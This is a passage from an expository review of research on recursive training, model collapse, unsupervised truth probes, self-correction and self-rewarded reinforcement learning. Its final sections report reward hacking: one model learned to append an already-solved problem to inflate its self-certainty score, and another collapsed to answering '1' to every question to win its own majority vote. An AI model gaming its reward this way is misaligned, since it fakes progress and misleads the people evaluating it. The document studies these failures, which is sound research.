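The larger dataset is only part of the explanation. If every round replaces the data with a purely synthetic set of the same size as the accumulated one, the terms in the sum become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The error then reaches about 0.5 after 100 rounds and keeps growing slowly without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models, which still degraded on larger synthetic datasets, but more slowly.

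Accumulation was less effective at preventing collapse in another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which used models that generate pictures of faces. The models' error continued to rise slowly, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. Accumulation also doesn't improve the models. In the straight-line example, every later model has a larger expected error than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a related finding that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

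Model collapse is a serious risk when a loop discards its original data, and keeping the data greatly reduces that risk. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* describes training only on the previous model's output as a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

### Drift

A model can keep its variety and still move away from the truth. To isolate this effect, go back to the bell curve with n = 100, but hold its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, at 1. The average of 100 samples usually misses the current mean by about 0.1 in one direction or the other. The next round starts from the new mean, so it has nothing to pull it back:

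new mean = old mean + random error

This is a random walk. After t rounds, the typical distance from the starting point is √(t/n), or one standard deviation after 100 rounds.

Now let a share α of each round's samples come fresh from the original source, which has mean m:

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × m + random error

Each round removes a fraction α of the existing deviation before adding a new error. The table shows the typical distance from m, in standard deviations, for a model that starts at m.

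| Fresh samples per 100 | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Even one fresh sample in a hundred is enough to keep the typical error bounded.

If each round also re-estimates the variance by maximum likelihood, the variance tends to shrink, so a loop without fresh samples takes smaller and smaller steps. Its mean eventually settles about one original standard deviation from its starting point, and the model then gives nearly identical outputs in every round. Another run would settle on a different mean, but someone looking at only one run's outputs might think the model had converged on the right answer.

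### What happens as the outside signal vanishes

The January 2026 version of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* bases a proof on these two processes. The model in the proof trains on a mixture of its own output and outside data, where α is the share of outside data. The proof concludes that recursive training degenerates as α goes to zero.

With no outside data, the training loss of a successor R on the output of the current model Q is

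loss = entropy of Q + KL(Q, R)

The entropy measures the variety of Q's output and doesn't depend on R. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q, so perfect training changes nothing. Imperfect training adds errors that don't tend to improve the model. Training on finite samples also reduces the variety of the output, and its mean takes a random walk. According to the January proof, a loop approaches this condition as its share of outside data disappears.

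A later version of the paper corrects the claim about vanishing shares. Without sampling noise, the fraction of the initial error left after t rounds is

(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₜ)

The outside share can shrink toward zero and still eliminate the initial error, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. If the share is 1/2 in round one, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only about 1 percent of the initial error remains after 100 rounds, and the error continues to shrink. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum stays bounded and about half of the initial error remains forever. With finite samples, the loop also needs enough fresh examples to outweigh the noise, and it will have enough if the number per round grows without limit.

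The correction doesn't help a loop with no outside data, because every factor in the product is then 1. But the result applies only to closed-loop density matching, in which a model trains to reproduce the distribution of its own outputs. The January version explicitly excludes systems with a constant supply of outside data, fixed axioms with an unchanging evaluator, or a formally specified environment.

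When a verifier selects outputs, the model learns from the accepted answers instead of everything it produced. The best successor is then no longer a copy of the current model, so the central step of the proof doesn't apply. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won.

The proof also doesn't cover a closed loop in which the model verifies its own answers. The selection gives that loop's training a direction, but the proof doesn't show whether the direction is right. According to the later version of the paper, when the same model makes and judges the proposals, its score may rise because it agrees with itself more, not because it has become more competent.

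### Settling on a consistent falsehood

Some loops that train on generated data do not collapse. In *iterated learning*, each learner learns from the output of the one before it, as each generation of children learns a language from the last. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which this process can stabilise on well-structured data. But the structure depends on how the networks learn, so its stability is not evidence that it matches anything outside them.

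A model might avoid this problem if truth had a recognisable structure of its own. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use such a structure to find knowledge stored in a model, even when the model's answers are wrong. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, directly tests whether consistency can identify a latent standard. It doesn't retrain the language model, but its labels could serve as pseudo-labels in a loop.

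The method turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The language model reads both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtract the average activation for each kind of statement, so that the word "yes" or "no" doesn't itself give an easy way to separate them. A small classifier, called a probe, then converts the activations into P(yes) and P(no), the probabilities that each statement is true. Training the probe minimises

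[P(yes) + P(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)]²

The first part of the loss requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The second requires a definite answer, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by always giving 0.5. The loss is 1.45 when the probe gives both statements 0.9, 0.25 when it gives both 0.5, and 0 when it gives one statement 1 and the other 0.

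Across ten datasets and five language models, these probes answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of the probes didn't fall. This suggests that the model still encoded the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

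The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers chose whichever side gave higher accuracy on the test questions. They proposed using statements joined by "and" to decide this without labels, at least in principle. But telling truth from its exact opposite is only part of the difficulty.

### Two labellings with no contradictions

Suppose one probe follows correct addition, and another follows the rule that nobody ever carries a digit:

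| Question | Correct addition | Addition without carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Is 340 + 68 equal to 408? | yes | no |
| Is 340 + 68 equal to 308? | no | yes |
| Is 250 + 75 equal to 325? | yes | no |
| Is 120 + 24 equal to 144? | yes | yes |

If each probe gives probability 1 to its chosen answer and 0 to the other, both have zero loss on every question. Adding more sums wouldn't distinguish them, because each rule gives a definite answer to any sum.

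Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question can achieve zero loss. If P(yes) = h and P(no) = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The loss only penalizes departures from these two conditions, so it is zero whether h represents truth, a common misconception, or the presence of the letter k in the question.

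They also proved a version for probes that aren't fully certain. Replacing each probability with 1 minus itself on any set of questions reverses the answers to those questions without changing how far each pair is from adding up to 1. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The total loss also stays the same if the confidence term is corrected to be symmetrical.

These theorems prove that bad probes with an optimal loss exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may be unable to express many of these bad solutions, and training could still usually find truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested experimentally which feature the probes would learn.

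In one experiment, researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, but many of them identified the final word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a supposed expert whose verdicts were random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, although they might only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

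The researchers planted these distractions, so the experiments don't measure how often the problem arises naturally. But accuracy on questions that test common misconceptions also changed when they only reworded the prompt. The probes also tended to agree with a standard statistical method that picks out the largest difference between the activations and ignores consistency. This suggests that contrast-consistent search finds truth when truth is the most prominent feature, and that the consistency condition contributes little.

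Burns has argued that few features in a model would resemble truth as closely as its actual knowledge does, so researchers could list them and identify which one is that knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of political groups, religions and individual people, and many of those sets of beliefs are internally consistent.

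Stronger consistency tests would eliminate some rival rules, but not necessarily the wrong one in the table. Addition without carrying gives the same total in any order, so rearranging a sum would never reveal a conflict. A learner could still reject 308 because it is smaller than 340, but only if it already knew part of the standard it was supposed to learn from consistency.

### What more samples, more data or a better prior can fix

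Using more samples per round slows both the loss of variety and the drift. If each round of the bell-curve loop used 10,000 samples instead of 100, about 99 percent of the expected variance would remain after 100 rounds, and the typical drift at a constant variance would be 0.1 standard deviations instead of 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data a loop needs to avoid collapse. In the simple bell-curve and resampling models, this depends on how quickly the number of samples grows. If it doubles every round from 100, the loop loses only about 2 percent of its expected variety, however long it runs. If it grows by 100 per round, the loss never stops, although it becomes extremely slow.

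None of this helps a loop whose model consistently makes the same mistake. If the model usually gives the wrong answer 308, taking a million samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often it does so. This is like Wittgenstein's example of buying more copies of the same newspaper to check whether its report is true.

Keeping the original data limits both collapse and drift, but it also preserves any errors in that data. In the straight-line example, the noise from the first dataset stays in the fit at full strength in every later round. Fresh data can gradually correct this kind of sampling error, but not an error that is also in its source. The remedy holds later models close to the original data, whether or not that data is correct. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with children's stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so retaining them kept the later models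 close to what two earlier models had produced.

A better prior could help a loop avoid the wrong standard, because it can favour one consistent labelling over another. Coherence optimisation relies on this when it uses a pretrained model to judge which sets of answers are likely. But a prior can also favour the wrong labelling. A prior weighted towards simple rules, for example, might favour addition without carrying, which has one fewer step than ordinary addition.

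The January version of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* proposes a preference for short programs to protect against drift, because small random errors can move a number slightly but can't turn one program into a slightly different one. This is plausible, but this preference would hold a model to a wrong program as firmly as to a right one. That version also claims that such a prior could escape the data-processing inequality. The later version withdraws this claim and says instead that a good prior can make existing information easier to find.

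A small amount of outside information can identify the correct rule when consistency alone cannot. One reliable answer to whether 340 + 68 is 408 shows which of the two rules in the table is correct. If a prior had narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 labellings, ten well-chosen answers could identify the correct one, because each answer can eliminate about half the remaining labellings. Without such a prior, every labelling is possible, and the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to any other.

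## Experiments on models that revise their own answers

The easiest way to test whether a model can correct itself without outside information is to ask it to check and revise its answer. Researchers call the revision *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside signal about whether its first answer was right. Revising an answer doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't a training loop in itself. But a loop that trains on revised answers can benefit only if they are better on average than the first ones, which researchers can test by scoring both.

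Early results looked very good. Later ones looked bad, and much of the difference came from how the experimenters had set up the comparison.

### Large gains in style, almost none in mathematics

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a single model write an answer, write feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using the feedback. The cycle could repeat up to four times. The prompt contained examples of good feedback, which named a specific fault and suggested a fix. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback might point out that a formula gives the total in one step.

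They tried this on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using every concept on a long list | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The scores in the first two rows are the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred that version. The other rows give the percentage of concepts included, programs improved and problems solved.

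The feedback contributed to some of these gains. ChatGPT scored 43.2 on reversing sentiment with specific feedback, 31.2 with vague feedback, and 0 when it revised without feedback. People also preferred ChatGPT's refined answers to all four separate first attempts, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

In mathematics, though, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time. About a quarter of its first answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The gain from revision rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

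Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematics solutions by hand, and found that most failed because the model gave itself bad feedback. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 percent of them and misidentified where the error was in 33 percent. Only 6 percent failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

### What an answer key adds

Other early studies had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of the best-known studies, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

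The researchers tested models with and without this help. The model first answered a question. In one version, the second prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The third prompt was for an improved answer, and the model could go through the review twice. The questions came from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and HotpotQA has questions that require several facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

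| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The model isn't shown the correct answer, but with the key, the review ends as soon as the model gets it right. The model therefore can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, so its accuracy can't fall.

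An answer key is a big advantage on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA gives five options, so a program that guessed at random among the remaining options would fix a quarter of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. That would raise accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 percent without any reasoning. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent, so guessing with an answer key could account for nearly all of its gain.

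Reviews sometimes helped. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. When it reviewed the answer, it corrected the total to $24. But across GSM8K, GPT-3.5's reviews turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

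Whether review helps depends on the model's initial accuracy as well as its skill at reviewing. If a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

A model that starts at 50 percent accuracy improves if it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 95 percent, it has to fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it fixes 40 percent of its wrong answers, for example, it gains 2 percentage points, but spoiling just over 2 percent of its right answers cancels that gain.

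A prompt that asks for problems may encourage a model to find some that aren't there. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wording, such as asking the model to verify whether its answer was correct. The accuracy of Llama-2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, still fell on GSM8K from 62.0 percent to between 30.5 and 41.5 percent after two reviews, depending on the prompt.

The evidence that review harmed the answers of GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, is much weaker. Its score fell from 91.5 percent to 90 or 91 percent. The test had only 200 questions, so the smaller of these losses was a single question. The results do suggest that review didn't help.

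### Fairer comparisons

A review can also look useful because the first prompt was poor. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly tell it to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt. GPT-3.5 then included 81.8 percent of the concepts on its first attempt, compared with the 67.0 percent that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Applying Self-Refine to these better first attempts lowered the score to 75.1 percent. The original gain in this task seems to have come from an instruction that people wrote but didn't state clearly until the feedback prompt.

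Self-correction also takes extra computation that could be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics problems and then debate their answers for two rounds, which produced nine responses per question. Debate raised accuracy from 76.7 percent for a single answer to 83.0 percent, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent.

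In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work published up to May 2024. For a fair test, they require the first answer to be the best the model can give with the information available during review. Some methods searched the web only when checking an answer, so searching before the first answer might have produced the same improvement. Running code during review is fairer because the model has to write a program before anyone can run it.

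By this standard, they found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The obstacle was that models couldn't reliably generate feedback on their own answers, although they could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback.

Some tasks are exceptions because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question. If a puzzle asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the model can calculate the expression's value. The survey therefore supports self-correction where this difference, called the generation-verification gap, is large. In the puzzle, the question gives the standard, so the model doesn't have to discover one.

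Kamoi and colleagues also point out that most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including the negative ones, used simple feedback prompts. Better prompts might improve the results, so the failures of 2023 don't establish a permanent limit.

### Finding mistakes and repairing them

Tyen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 located the first mistake only about half the time, separately tested whether a model could repair a mistake once told where it was. They collected 2,186 worked solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first mistake in each, by hand for most of the tasks. When a model was told where the first mistake was and restarted from there, it performed better on all five tasks and did little damage to solutions that already had the right answer.

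This helps explain why models could use feedback that they couldn't write. But the marked locations were an outside signal, and they revealed that there was a mistake to repair as well as where to look. Revealing that a mistake exists is much of the help that an answer key provides.

More thorough checking didn't solve the problem. When models judged every step separately, they found more of the real mistakes but also reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues then used these reports to predict whether the final answers were right. In most tasks, 85 percent of the answers were wrong, so calling every answer wrong scored 78 out of 100 on their measure, and many of the models' scores were lower.

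A small classifier trained on labelled mistakes from other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model did. The skill of finding errors can evidently carry over from one task to another, but the classifier had to learn it from labels it hadn't produced itself.

The models in Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's small-model experiment had even more help, because they saw the correct answers while writing hints for themselves. They still gained only 4.4 percentage points. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, often because they were repetitive or included irrelevant statements.

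Igitkhanian and Arakelyan present this 4.4-point figure as an upper bound, since a model that can't explain its error when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. The design does favor a higher figure in some ways. Only wrong answers got a second attempt, so the models couldn't change right answers to wrong ones. The figure also includes any problems the models would have solved on a second attempt without a hint.

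But the bound applies to writing and using hints, and models have other ways to correct themselves. Many good mathematicians can't write a helpful hint without revealing the answer, and a model that can't do this might still fix its mistake by solving the problem again. The experiment also averages over limits on output length, some as low as 256 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which leaves very little room for a model that works through problems at length. All the models were small, so the result can't set a limit for much larger ones.

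### The same mistake, from the user or from the model

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by presenting the same mistake in two ways. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter begins the model's reply with the answer 3. The model then continues the reply as if it had written the mistake itself.

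Tsui measures the difference with a *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when the mistake is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. If it reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time after the user's mistake and 15 percent of the time after its own, the blind spot is 75 percent. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. The tests ranged from trivial questions to long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

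These mistakes were planted, and many were easy for the model to recognise. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as if they came from a user. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

The two results are compatible because the blind spot is measured against what a model can already do for a user, while the smaller figures are shares of all the uncorrected mistakes in the sample. The models had the knowledge to correct at least 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these mistakes, but may not have known how to correct the rest. A training loop has to deal with a model's real mistakes, so passing its answers to another copy of the same model would probably correct only a small share of them.

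Planted mistakes are still useful for studying why a model doesn't use its knowledge. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, although the word adds no information about the problem. In two smaller models, Tsui also compared the internal activations when the user made a mistake with those when the model made the same mistake. Shifting the activations towards the user-mistake pattern made the models correct more of their own mistakes. So at least some failures to self-correct come from how a model treats its own text.

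However, every answer in these tests contained a mistake, so the scores do not measure how often a model would abandon a right answer after "Wait". A model that always doubted itself would do well here, but it would do badly in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where most of GPT-4's first answers to mathematics problems were right.

### Training a model to revise

Training can address both sides of this problem by rewarding a model for fixing wrong answers and keeping right ones. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method called SCoRe, in which the model answers a problem and then tries again without being told whether its first answer was right. During training, an automatic check compares both answers with the correct one to determine the reward.

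A model trained this way could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe uses two stages to prevent this. The first stage rewards the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would give, so the model has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5 percent for the original model. The bigger change was that it replaced a right answer with a wrong one on only 1.4 percent of problems, down from 15.8 percent for the original model.

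A model trained with SCoRe on one set of programming problems improved its second answers by 12.2 points on another set, HumanEval. A model fine-tuned to imitate corrections, using pairs of wrong and right programs, became almost as good as the SCoRe model at repairing a fixed collection of faulty code, but worse than the original model at correcting its own. Its training pairs contained different mistakes from the ones it later made, whereas SCoRe trains a model on the mistakes it is currently making.

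SCoRe needs no answer key after training, so its revisions count as intrinsic self-correction. But training relies on the key as an outside signal. The model can apply a standard alone only after training has used the key thousands of times to identify which revisions were improvements.

### Reasoning models

Many newer models make such corrections before they give an answer. *Reasoning models* such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long working, often with remarks like "wait" or "let me check". Their developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward may depend only on the final answer, so nobody has to label which of the model's own checks were useful. If solutions in which the model checks its work are more often right, the training makes checking more common.

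Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections of training examples. The typical example written for ordinary models contained none, while the typical example of reasoning models' output contained 30 in one large collection and 170 in another. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot for planted mistakes. When Tsui fine-tuned an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Almost none of the examples involved mathematics, but the model improved on mathematical tests, which suggests it had learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

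Qwen3-14B allows a particularly clear comparison because users can turn its long reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it reached the right answer after 11.7 percent of its planted mistakes. This rose to 84.3 percent with reasoning on, and to 86.8 percent with reasoning off but "Wait" added. Since adding one word was enough to bring out the knowledge needed to fix these mistakes, reasoning can't have supplied all of it. This fits the idea of a latent standard that the model holds but doesn't always apply. Some of that knowledge may have come from Qwen3's earlier training on checkable problems.

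The older results on locating errors also no longer hold for the best reasoning models. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used the same dataset as Tyen and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 found the first mistake about 84 percent of the time, averaged over the five tasks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4 under its best prompt. But a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama scored 25 percent on logical deduction, below GPT-4's 41 percent with a similar whole-solution prompt.

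This makes it risky to treat the experiments of 2023 as evidence about current models. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) still cite Huang and colleagues to show that contemporary models can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback, though Huang and colleagues tested none of the reasoning models that came later.

It is easier to measure whether a model can find mistakes in someone else's solution than whether it can recover from its own. To get closer to measuring recovery, von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through solutions that had led to right answers, replaced or added a step, and let the models continue. The new step might contain faulty logic, a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model produced eight continuations for each interrupted solution,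 and the researchers counted it as robust in that case if at least five reached the right answer.

The models recovered almost every time in most conditions. Larger models did better, and interruptions near the start did more harm than later ones. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading steps sometimes more than tripled the length of the working. Expressions of doubt seemed to help the models detect problems. When another model paraphrased the earlier working in a more polished style, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell, even though the paraphrase was meant to preserve the content.

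The models did much better than the early experiments would have suggested, but their task was also easier. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and they usually changed only one step, so the rest of the working still contradicted the mistake. A model that misunderstands a problem from the start may have no such contradiction to notice.

A harder test would ask reasoning models to review finished answers, both right and wrong, without telling them which were which. Samanta and colleagues came closer to this in their experiments, and found a smaller gain without an outside check than with one. Even when models can sometimes correct themselves, knowing when to try still helps a lot.

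## Experiments that train models to reason on rewards they compute themselves

Since 2025, several groups have gone beyond having models revise single answers and have used reinforcement learning to train them on rewards the models compute themselves. These experiments mostly use mathematics and programming problems with known answers. The researchers keep the answers out of the training loop but can use them to check whether the model is improving.

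### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trained models on the questions later used to test them, but without the correct answers. The model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer became the pseudo-label. Training then used 32 of those answers, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

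Training lasted 80 episodes (roughly, passes through the questions) on AIME 2024, a 30-question exam for strong American high-school students, and 10 episodes on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
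|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Some models did better than voting alone would allow. After a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AMC, an easier competition, its average accuracy was over 20 points higher than that of the original model's majority vote. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model couldn't have beaten the original vote, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, which memorising the voted answers can't explain.

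But the models may not have learned much mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3 percent of the medium-difficulty ones, so it had some difficulty besides the mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2 percent of them in an average of 624 tokens. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give an answer and stop. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

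The same model's score on GPQA rose from 24.9 to 26.1 percent, where guessing would score 25. A vote can strengthen a model's tendency to answer correctly, but this model had almost no such tendency on these questions.

Zuo and colleagues also explain how a loop can learn from pseudo-labels that are mostly wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was right on only 37 percent of questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Most rewards were right because the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 204, and in 20 attempts the model gives it once, gives 17 three times, and gives 16 other wrong answers once each. The pseudo-label is then 17, but the 16 other wrong answers still correctly get zero, so 80 percent of the rewards are right.

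This explanation overstates how much the rewards help. In the example, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, so the update makes 17 more likely and 204 less likely. The model can still improve overall if the benefit of training on questions with correct pseudo-labels outweighs the harm from updates like this one, but the 92 percent figure doesn't show that it will.

### Rewarding confidence

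A loop can also use the model's confidence as the reward, without comparing final answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their version Intuitor. Whenever a model writes a token, it first gives a probability to every token it could write. The reward measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(equal probabilities, model's probabilities)

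If there were only four possible tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.25, its self-certainty would be zero. It would be 0.43 if one token had probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one had 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The loop samples seven answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average self-certainty more likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH. For comparison, they also trained it with an answer key and with majority voting. The last two columns of the table are programming tests.

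| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics than models rewarded for matching an answer key, but better in programming, although all the training problems were mathematical. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty helped with programming because it rewards the whole answer and not only the result. Models trained this way often began to reason in ordinary prose before writing code.

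After only ten updates of 128 problems each, the self-certainty model scored 81.1 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 percent on MATH, about as high as at the end of training. The model trained with the answer key was at 75.8 and 59.6 percent by then, and it continued to improve. We would expect a loop that brings out existing ability to improve quickly and soon stop. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K, but most of that rise must come from learning to respond properly, because it had been answering chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

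In another experiment, a frozen copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty scores. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy then collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model calculated the scores, although that may not be enough to prevent it in longer runs. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) asks whether average self-certainty can produce lasting improvement, and proposes using it more selectively to sustain the gains.

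### Giving the same answer to everything

Longer training on majority votes can fail badly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on separate exams. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 answers per problem. With each training set, accuracy peaked at about twice that of the original model. For the MATH problems and old AIME exams, the peak was about as high as when the model trained with an answer key.

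The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Here the self-rewarded model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 percent of the level that training with an answer key eventually reached. It then fell sharply while the answer-key model kept improving. By step 1,200, the self-rewarded model was writing incoherent text and answering 1 to every question.

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to track. A model rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers can do this by giving the same answer to every problem. Suppose it solves each hard problem on 40 percent of its attempts, and the right answer always wins the vote. Its average reward is 0.4. If it always answered "1", every attempt would match the vote, and its average reward would be 1. Solving every problem correctly would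 also earn a reward of 1, but always writing "1" is much easier to learn. If an answer key determined the reward, always writing "1" would earn almost nothing.

It also makes sense that the collapse is sudden. Once the answer 1 wins the vote on a few questions, training makes it more common on those questions and probably on others too, where it then wins more votes. The same spread between questions lets a loop beat the original vote, but here it spreads a bad answer. Shafayat and colleagues saw the model's self-computed reward jump to its highest level yet as its accuracy collapsed.

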